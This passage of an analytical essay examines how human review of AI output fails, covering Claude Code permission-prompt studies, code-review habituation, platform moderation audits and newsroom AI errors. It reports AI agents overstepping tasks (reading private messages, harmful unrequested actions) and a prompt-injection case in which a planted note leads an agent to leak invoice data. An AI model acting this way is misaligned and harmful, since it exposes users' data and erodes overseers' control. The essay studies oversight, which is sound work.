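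It matters which of these happened, because under Anoki's rules one scene with a wrong product is enough to reject an ad, and by the reviewers' marks 117 of the 120 ads would fail. The company deliberately set the judge to flag too much, since a missed defect can reach customers, while a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click. That reasoning depends on reviewers rejecting the false flags.

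### One dangerous command

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command from an AI agent. It used Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask users for permission before running a command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

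Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that it had allowed, so 110 got past both. Having testers like these review commands after the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The drop is what habituation would produce after a long run of harmless requests.

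But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people early and late in a session. If testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between the testers. Habituation during the session also doesn't explain most of the failure, since testers who saw the command early already missed it about 83% of the time. They may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in other work, not understood the command, or not cared.

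The testers were working in a test environment, so they had some reason not to care. A developer whose own files were at risk might have looked harder. Being evaluated should, if anything, have made the testers more careful, but they had no reason to think the evaluation focused on the permission prompts. I think 13.6% is a poor estimate for developers in general, but the experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command most of the time. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

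The company published the result in its announcement making the automated check the default, and the company benefits if customers let its agent run longer without interruption. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his weblog (2026) that people get tired of confirming actions and that the check is the better solution. But he noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of the company's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

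Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Some of its actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table shows results for participants who reviewed actions one at a time through ordinary prompts.

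| Experiment | How common bad actions were | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session, among many prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% |

Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each action, so their higher catch rate did not come from long deliberation. They reviewed only 18 actions, each described in plain language, and had no other work to do. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and saw a bad command once. This suggests that reviewers miss many more bad actions when those actions are rare and the reviewers have other work to do, though the experiments also differed in their participants and in what counted as a bad action. For example, an assistant that buys unrequested travel insurance has overstepped, but some people may have been glad to have it.

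### Approvals that rise with experience

Software projects where people review code written by AI agents provide better evidence of how the same reviewers change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

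In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June while approval of agents' changes rose, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so smaller changes don't explain the rise either.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains the rise in approvals, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, so comments would fall along with objections even if everyone read as closely as before. The agents' code may also have improved, though the researchers could not measure its quality. Approval rose with a reviewer's own experience rather than with the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But reviewers may have learned which tasks the agents handle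 well and given them more of those.

Workload probably contributed too. The median time between the submission of a change and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That figure includes the wait before the review began, so it doesn't show whether reviewers read faster or slower. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and the rest did not change.

### Permission in advance

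A user who is tired of prompts can also turn them off. Claude Code lets people give standing permission for some or all kinds of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any code in a programming language such as Python, so it can do almost anything without asking. 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

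A developer can sensibly let an agent tidy the layout of code without asking, because this gives up very little protection. But in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and shouldn't be taken as a sign of growing trust.

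Reports of problems suggest that missing review is a bigger problem than bad review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through without any prompt, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do; some reports fall under both. These counts cover only reported problems, so they don't measure how risky each way of working is.

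Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of standing permission. New users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user steps in. The company concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

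That would mean replacing review before release with supervision of a running system. The interruptions show that experienced users pay attention to the work, but mostly for reasons other than safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who steps in to explain how the project is organised may still miss a command that deletes a database, or may notice it only after the database is gone. The most experienced users also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

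In Anthropic's data on sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Manual approval therefore doesn't prevent all such harm. But users chose which mode to work in, an AI model graded the sessions, and all of them had already been flagged, so the percentages are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

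Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people who get fewer prompts will read the remaining ones more carefully. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private data). They then saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task.

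Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the group with rules, participants approved 133 at the prompt, so careless "allow" rules were not the main problem. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan could not establish why, but people who have written rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk. The two groups were also not perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the group with rules.

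### Single actions and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for whole tasks, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They might do so because a plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms of what the user wanted, and usually comes before the work has started, when changes are easier to make. A permission prompt interrupts the work and often shows a line of code.

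*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how different agents ask for approval. It finds that the most common prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line and give the reviewer the least information. Plans and previews of file changes give the most. Reviewing plans is also a better use of time. Yan's participants took 8 seconds per action, and at that rate 60 prompts would take 8 minutes, which is long enough to read most plans properly and think about them.

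However, the difference between 39% and 3% depends on how many items deserve rejection, as with the approval rates discussed earlier, so it doesn't measure how carefully people check. Most commands in a coding session are harmless, while a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. Someone who rejects a plan because they prefer a different database has made a useful decision but hasn't caught an error. Comparing how carefully people review plans and commands would require planting flaws in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands.

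People may also follow an agent's lead on larger decisions more than their rejections suggest. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices in the analysis, the researchers randomly assigned the agent one of two defensible options to argue for. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all when explaining their choices. Nobody had made a mistake, since both options were defensible, but if experts adopt whichever approach the agent favours, they would probably also accept many plans with a flawed approach.

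Reviewers can also miss different problems when they check a plan than when they check a single action. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The original plan was fine, and the request looks fine by itself because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer has to compare the request with both the user's instruction and the agent's earlier actions.

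Their experiment suggests that this lack of context explains much of why people fail to catch bad actions. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. They approved 32.5% when they could also see the user's instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when the same facts were arranged around a short summary of what the action would do. With only 20 people in each group, the difference between the log and the summary could easily be chance. Volunteers took a median of 39 seconds with the log and 33 with the summary, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. With either of the longer prompts, a developer who gets a hundred a day would spend about an hour on them instead of under half an hour, and that kind of burden leads people to switch the prompts off.

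Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which put the approval rate at 93% before the later figure of 97%, concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but that review will only work if they can see more than the next command.

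## Content moderation: audits of human review at platform scale

Content moderators have to keep up with everyone who posts on a platform, whereas a developer who approves an agent's commands has to keep up with only one agent. Most of what moderators are supposed to stop is already online when they see it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must file a record each time they restrict a user's content, and publish regular reports. The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million such records for the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

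### From flag to appeal

X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September, apparently of 2024, describes the usual workflow. Software searches for posts that may break the rules, using keywords and classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post is to be a violation. If a classifier has been accurate enough in the past, the software may act on its own. Otherwise the post goes into a queue for human review. Moderators also review posts that users report. They check each post against X's rules and, if it breaks none, against local law. They can pass unclear cases to colleagues, specialists and finally the company's lawyers.

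In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. Users can also take disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes submitted between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content.

People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so these figures aren't error rates for moderation as a whole. Appeals are also more likely to expose false alarms than missed violations. Someone whose harmless post is removed has a good reason to complain, but a hateful post that stays up leads to an appeal only if somebody reports it and keeps pursuing it.

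### Seconds per post, hours per order

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 report by Paul Barrett in which moderators handled 600 to 800 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that is an average of 36 to 48 seconds per item.

The rules moderators apply in those seconds are long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policies, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. Reading Meta's once would take nearly two hours, so moderators have to work largely from memory. People in the emissions experiment missed most breaches even with the rules on screen.

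Some posts also take longer to judge than others. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented posts and asked which was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, since they had to weigh context such as the topic and the replies. They weren't professional moderators and had no quota to meet. A moderator who has to average 36 seconds per post can spend 31% longer on a hard one, about 47 seconds, only by spending less time on easy ones.

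Legal deadlines are much longer. EU rules on terrorist content give a platform one hour to carry out a removal order. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists only 12 posts and 3 accounts removed under such orders in 2025. According to the European Commission, an EU code of conduct sets a 24-hour target for reviewing hate speech reports from specialist organisations. Social Media Today reports that TikTok, in its first report under this code, said it reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. X's older DSA report lists 14 other removal orders from national authorities, with median handling times between about 6 and 47 hours depending on the country and type of content.

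The law allows an hour for one terrorism order, enough time for a moderator to make 75 to 100 ordinary decisions. The pressure on each decision therefore comes mainly from the amount of work. Users sent X 224 million reports in the first half of 2024, according to Digiday, and X's report from about that time lists 1,275 moderators worldwide. Assuming 125 working days in half a year, that is about 1,400 reports per moderator per day, roughly twice what Barrett's moderators could handle. The real queue is probably shorter, because several people often report the same post and software can deal with some reports. But moderators also review posts that the software flags, so they may still have more work than they can handle.

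### What software decides alone

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. That percentage covers only removed videos, so it excludes those that moderators watched and left up, as well as harmful ones that nobody noticed.

The other 5.9% comes to about 6.1 million removals. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU, or about 13 removals per moderator per working day. They presumably spend most of their time on videos they leave up, appeals and other work. At Barrett's pace, checking each automated removal once would take 1,000 to 1,300 full-time moderators. Videos may well take longer to check, but a human check on every removal doesn't look impossible for a company of this size. Watching everything the software lets through would be a far larger job.

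On other platforms, it is hard to tell how large a role people play in moderation decisions. In the EU database for the second half of 2025, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation. X also dated practically all its decisions to the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated but described extensive automation in their own reports. A record marked "manual" could therefore reflect a careful human decision, a nominal one or a reporting error.

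The platforms' accuracy figures are no more reassuring. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, meaning it caught about one or two of every thousand violations. If YouTube used the standard definitions, these figures imply that only about 1.1% of the content broke the rules, so software that flagged almost nothing would still be right about almost all of it. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% (after rounding) and a recall of 52%.

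### One day of tweets, five months later

Tonneau and colleagues checked which posts stayed online instead of relying on the platforms' own figures. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022, each recorded about ten minutes after it appeared. They then drew a sample of 540,000 original tweets, in eight languages and from four countries where English dominated on Twitter. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's hate speech policy at the time.

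On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day, of which 11,000 were violent. A typical user would have seen a hateful tweet roughly every two days.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The 20.4% that were gone included tweets that users had deleted themselves, so that figure overstates how many Twitter removed. Account suspensions, which only Twitter could impose, removed 8.6%.

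Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than harmless ones, depending on the control variables. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate, or popular hateful tweets than obscure ones, though the sample contained too few hateful tweets to detect small differences.

Many scams come from automated accounts that behave oddly, which may make them easier to find. When the researchers controlled for signs of automation and other account features, the gap for scams shrank by only about a quarter. This suggests that Twitter could remove a lot of content when it prioritized doing so.

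Outsiders can't see which tweets reached a human moderator, so the 80% isn't a miss rate for moderators. A hateful tweet may have stayed up because no software flagged it, because it never reached the front of the queue, or because a moderator reviewed it and left it up.

The audit also mostly describes Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in late October 2022. The five months include the sale, but the old moderation team was still there for about the first of them, and Twitter did not promptly remove even blatant calls for violence. An earlier study of English tweets from 2020, which Tonneau and colleagues cite, found an even lower removal rate of 3.6% after one month.

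### Putting the worst first

Tonneau and colleagues then examined whether software could have done better by testing widely used hate speech classifiers and GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI released well after the tweets appeared. None could decide reliably on its own. A strict threshold missed much of the hate speech, while a loose one flagged many acceptable tweets. Many of the false alarms were insults that didn't target a protected group, or tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it.

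The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A moderator reading tweets at random would find one hateful tweet in about 345, but one reading only that top group would find roughly one in 22. Ranking can therefore help moderators find many times more hateful tweets per hour, but they still read long runs of acceptable tweets in between, and habituation is likely during those runs.

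In their simulation of human review, the researchers also took into account how many people were likely to see a tweet:

priority = hatefulness score × log(1 + early engagement)

Early engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from outweighing all the others. This works well because a few hateful tweets get most of the attention. Two-thirds had no early engagement, and the top 11% had 80% of it.

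However, a tweet with no early engagement gets a priority of zero, no matter how hateful it is. This makes sense for reducing how much hate people see, but less so for a violent threat sent to one person, who may be the only reader who matters. A platform would probably want a separate queue for threats.

Newer models can probably give moderators a better queue of posts to review. Majumdar and colleagues annotated 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 2.7% of them unsafe, a category that includes adult content as well as hate and threats. Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and people, had caught 12% of the unsafe posts. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.5, caught 67%, and 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. These percentages rest on only about 27 unsafe posts. Moderators would still need to check the model's flags, because removing every flagged post would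 take down too many acceptable ones.

Platforms could also use software to rank posts by difficulty and send the hardest ones to people. Davidson found that six AI models wrote longer reasoning about the kinds of comparison that took people longer. The correlation between reasoning length and human decision time was 0.85 to 0.93 when averaged over types of offensive language, but only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions. The length of a model's reasoning may therefore help a platform decide which kinds of post need experienced moderators, but it is little help in picking out individual posts.

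### What more moderators would cost

The simulation used the number of moderators that X reported for each language in autumn 2023, and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. Each moderator read 100 tweets an hour, and three moderators read each tweet. With that staffing, review soon after posting would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over six languages and measured by early engagement. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

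The researchers also estimated what it would take to reach 80%. The costs below are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| Goal | Readers per tweet | Moderators, all eight languages | Cost, English | Cost, all eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 8.2% | 16.6% |
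| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 2.7% | 5.5% |

Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in German would cost about $21 million a year with three readers. The maximum fine under the German law then in force was €50 million, and the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not technical limits.

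I think this conclusion is largely right for English and German, but across all eight languages the technical limits matter more than it suggests. Much of the total cost comes from languages such as Arabic and Turkish, where the classifiers rank hate poorly, so people have to read many more tweets to find it. Better software would reduce that cost directly.

The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and remove it before more people see it. If they caught only 80% of the hateful tweets in front of them, the reduction in exposure would fall from 80% to about 64%. Three readers don't necessarily solve this. If the majority decides and the readers make mistakes independently, the catch rate of the group is

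3c² − 2c³

where c is the catch rate of one reader. Three readers who each catch 80% would together catch about 90%, but three who each catch 30% would together catch only 22%. Majority voting makes good reviewers better and poor reviewers worse. The native speakers who labelled the tweets agreed with each other only moderately, and they presumably worked under less pressure than moderators do.

The comparison with maximum fines also somewhat overstates how much the regulators deter platforms. The first fine under the DSA, which X received in December 2025, was €120 million for breaches of transparency rules. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would have cost Twitter about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of revenue. A company that weighs this cost against the fines it expects might still choose to pay the fine. In 2022, German law already required platforms to remove hate speech,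 yet Twitter removed no more of it in German than in languages without such a law.

### Fewer moderators in 2026

X and TikTok have far fewer moderators than they once did. X had 2,294 in November 2023 and 1,059 in its report on the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. X has said that its moderators handle cases from around the world, so the team serves more than the EU. Of the 1,275 moderators it had in 2024, only 15 had Spanish as their main working language and 5 had Portuguese. TikTok's EU moderators fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although that was 64 more than in the previous half-year.

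The simulation's estimate that X could prevent 24.5% of exposure was based on its larger 2023 staff. With about half as many people and the same software, X would prevent less, though better ranking could make up some of the difference.

X would also find the extra moderators harder to afford. Social Media Today reports that it earned $710 million from advertising in the first half of 2026 and about $1 billion a year from subscriptions. That suggests annual revenue of roughly $2.4 billion, excluding any other income. If the volume of posts hasn't changed, preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would now cost about 17% of that revenue, or just under 3% for English alone.

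In October 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, commented on X's first quarterly report on its handling of user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. X was reviewing these user reports faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. A platform can meet a target for review times by having moderators spend less time on each post, so a regulator that measures only speed could encourage worse decisions.

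Nobody can yet say whether 80% of hateful posts still stay up on X, because researchers lost much of the access that made the 2022 audit possible. That may change now that the European Commission has accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access to data, which it did in July 2026 (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### Review by the crowd

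X has presented Community Notes as a way to supplement its smaller moderation workforce, according to Social Media Today. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This gives X many more reviewers than it could hire, but they review posts only after publication, and readers don't see a note until someone has written it and enough others have rated it.

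This delay matters more when a post spreads quickly. Suppose a post gets half of its remaining views every five hours. A note that appears after five hours can reach half of the post's total audience, but one that appears after 15 hours can reach only an eighth. For a fast-spreading post, publishing the note a few hours sooner may do more good than improving its wording.

In 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes, which can shorten the wait for a note to be written. People still rate the notes, however, so the delay could move from writing to rating. If AI doubles the number of notes and people give no more ratings than before, each note will get half as many on average. Some notes, including good ones by human writers, will then appear later or never. X's moderator counts can't show whether there are already too many AI-written notes for the raters to keep up. Finding out would take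 figures, from before and after AI programs began writing, on how many notes get enough ratings and how long they wait for them. Ranking could help here too, if X showed raters the notes on the fastest-spreading posts first.

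## Newsroom and campaign cases

Human checks also fail in newsrooms and campaigns, even though these publish far less than a social media platform and should find it easier to have somebody read everything first. Volume is only part of the reason. Politico put AI text on its homepage without anyone editing it. At the Sacramento Bee, the reporters who knew a story best read the AI's version and let a mistake through.

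### Politico's live summaries

In 2024, journalists at Politico and its sister outlet E&E News ratified their first union contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering, and requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's jobs.

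That August, Politico ran AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention. Techdirt's *Politico's Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked 'AI' Continues To Go Terribly* cites Brian Merchant's reporting that editorial staff heard about the product an hour before it launched. The software soon misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother, and Politico took the entry down without publishing a correction. Weeks later, during the vice-presidential debate, the software repeated JD Vance's phrase "illegal immigrants", which Politico's writers may not use. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) adds that one summary used another banned phrase, "criminal migrants", and misattributed political actions.

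A simple program could have caught some of these errors by checking each summary against a list of names and banned phrases. But an editor has to know what happened to notice that a summary credits something to the wrong politician.

Accounts differ on how the summaries were checked. According to NewsGuild, the arbitrator who later heard the dispute found that they went onto the most prominent part of the homepage without human editing and outside the normal publishing system. MediaPost's *AI Fail*, which relies on Nieman Lab's account of the hearing transcript, describes the software as subject to editorial control but updating so quickly that editors could barely keep up. Both accounts can be true if editors monitored the summaries after they appeared and could take them down, but nobody had to approve them first.

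Politico therefore released the updates without reviewing them first, and any checking came late. The speed of the updates made late checking harder, but it is a weak excuse for skipping the initial review. Reading a 100-word summary takes about 25 seconds, and few people following a convention speech would have noticed that delay.

### Reports from "outside the newsroom"

In March 2025, Politico released Report Builder, a tool it had developed with the company Capitol AI for subscribers to its premium Pro service. A subscriber names a topic and receives a report of about 500 words that no editor has seen, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's journalists.

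In *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, Tani (2025) reports that a staff member asked Politico's AI tool what the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" were lobbying Congress about. Neither group exists, but the tool described their positions on data privacy and the taxation of tips. Another of the tool's reports treated the overturning of Roe v. Wade as something that might still happen, although Politico itself had broken that story in 2022. According to Techdirt, when Ariel Wittenberg, a reporter and chair of the union's unit, asked about President Biden's oil policies, every policy in the answer was one of Trump's. The answer cited real articles by her colleagues, so a subscriber might have blamed them for the mix-up.

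The staff were looking for errors, and the question about basket weavers was a trap, so we can't tell from these examples how often ordinary subscribers got false reports. But a Pro subscriber might well have asked about Biden's oil policies.

At the arbitration hearing, Politico's managers argued that its editorial standards did not apply to the tool. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, said it sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). Part of this argument is circular, because the union was complaining that nobody reviewed the reports, and Schatz used that lack of review to argue that the reports didn't have to meet the newsroom's standards.

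Politico's leadership had a better argument when it compared the tool to a search engine for the publication's own reporting. Nobody expects the operator of a search engine to read every result before the user does, and Politico prominently told users that they were testing an unfinished product. However, a search engine mainly points people to existing articles, while Report Builder wrote new claims and presented them under Politico's name. When asked about some of the faulty reports, Schatz said he would not publish them as articles because the information did not reflect reality.

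An editor could read a 500-word report in about two minutes, and one who covers energy would probably have noticed that it attributed the oil policies to the wrong president. But Politico had promised subscribers instant reports and deliberately skipped this review. Its product team corrected some errors that the newsroom pointed out, including the one about Roe v. Wade, but only after subscribers could have read them.

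The arbitrator ruled for the union on both tools on 26 November 2025. He accepted that AI is the better choice if speed is the goal, but found that these two tools could not match people on accuracy and accountability. Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision. In their statement, they did not dispute the errors but stressed that the company has to adapt quickly because technology firms are competing for its readers' attention. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints the statement in full.

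In May 2026, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This was 21 months after the convention, and Report Builder had apparently been available for 14 of those months. The union's contract let it force the company to act, but far too late to help anyone who had relied on a wrong report. The parties also agreed to have no AI reports at all, although they could have agreed to have an editor review them before release.

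### Reporters checking their own story

McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee and other local newspapers, uses a "content scaling agent" that runs on Anthropic's Claude to rewrite reporters' finished stories for different audiences. Under company policy, the reporters who wrote the original story must review the new version before publication.

In April 2026, the Bee used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) reports that one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women and that the reporters who reviewed it missed the mistake. After somebody noticed, the Bee removed the sentence but published no correction, apparently in breach of McClatchy's policy.

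McClatchy gives a milder account. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual. He said an editor changed it shortly after publication because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. By either account, an editor found a problem that the reviewers had let through, in an article where attribution matters a great deal.

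The reporters did review the material, and missing one error doesn't mean their review was nominal, because careful reviewers also miss errors. But the fix was an example of late review, and without a correction, people who had read the first version would not have learned that it contained an error.

Knowing the story well may even have made this mistake harder to see. The sentence probably contained details that the reporters recognised from their own work, attached to the wrong person. To be sure of catching the error, they would have had to go back to their notes on each woman. McClatchy also tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", which gave anyone who believed it little reason to check so closely.

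Setty suggests that the tool creates extra work for reporters, who have to look for mistakes they would not have made themselves. McClatchy says the tool frees reporters for original reporting. Both could be right, since rewriting a story by hand also takes time, but any estimate of the time saved should include the time needed to check the story properly against the notes. If reporters are expected to do that check in whatever time their other work leaves, the tool will look more efficient than it is.

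Reporters may also have their own reasons to approve a story. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), McClatchy puts reporters' names on AI-generated stories wherever a union contract doesn't prevent it. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman worry that if they refuse, they will fall behind in page views, which their managers track. A byline gives reporters a strong reason to check a story carefully, but concern about page views pushes them towards approving it. Reporters at the Bee withhold their names, and the stories there credit an editor and note that AI helped produce them.

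### A summary printed as a quotation

The New York Times published a false quotation from Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, in an article about Prime Minister Mark Carney. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the correction, which Setty reproduces, the Times said that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

By the newspaper's account, the reporter skipped the check. The Times's editorial principles already prohibit using generative AI without human guidance and review. The reporter was the Canada bureau chief, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation, and the Times did not blame a deadline in its correction. Searching for the source of a quotation usually takes a few minutes at most.

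Editors who read the article later had a harder task. A false quotation looks like any other once it is in a reporter's draft, and an editor who trusts the reporter has no reason to look it up. The best person to check AI output is the one who asked for it, because others may not know that it came from AI. A newsroom could make later checks easier by having reporters mark AI-generated passages in their drafts, though reporters would have to remember to do so.

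Tani reports that in 2025 an editor at Business Insider, which has the same owner as Politico, gave staff a reading list that included nonexistent books, possibly invented by an AI. The list did much less harm because it was only for staff, but a quick search for each title would have prevented the error.

At the Times, the union wants a contract clause requiring human oversight of all AI use. Managers struck down or altered most of its AI proposals, including that one, at a bargaining session in April 2026. They say they need flexibility because the technology is changing, according to CJR. Politico's experience suggests that the clause would let the union take a breach to an arbitrator, whereas a newspaper can overlook a breach of its own principles, though a contract wouldn't have made the bureau chief look up the quotation.

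### The checks nobody hears about

These cases came to light because someone had a reason to publicise them. Politico's union was in a dispute with the company, and Setty's article appeared in a column that singles out bad journalism. An editor who deletes an invented quotation before publication has no such reason. Successful checks therefore almost never become public, and we can't use a list of failures to estimate how often review works.

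Suppose a newspaper's AI tool produces 1,000 stories, 50 of which contain a serious error. If reporters catch 49 of them, the catch rate is 98% and readers see one bad story. Readers would also see one bad story if the tool made only one serious error and reporters missed it, but the catch rate would be zero. The Bee's article is consistent with either case. To tell them apart, McClatchy would have to publish how many faulty drafts its reporters stopped and have someone else recheck a sample of the drafts they approved.

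The reported failures are also probably the easier ones to notice. Anyone who knows how to spell a name can spot a misspelling, and a politician can deny a false quotation. Hardly anyone outside the newsroom would notice that an AI summary had left out the most important part of a speech.

These cases are useful for learning how review fails. Politico had never assigned an editor to approve the material, so faster editing would not have helped. At the Bee, someone did review the article but may have lacked the time or notes they needed. Requiring human review of every story would address the problem at Politico but not the one at the Bee.

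### Campaign ads in hours

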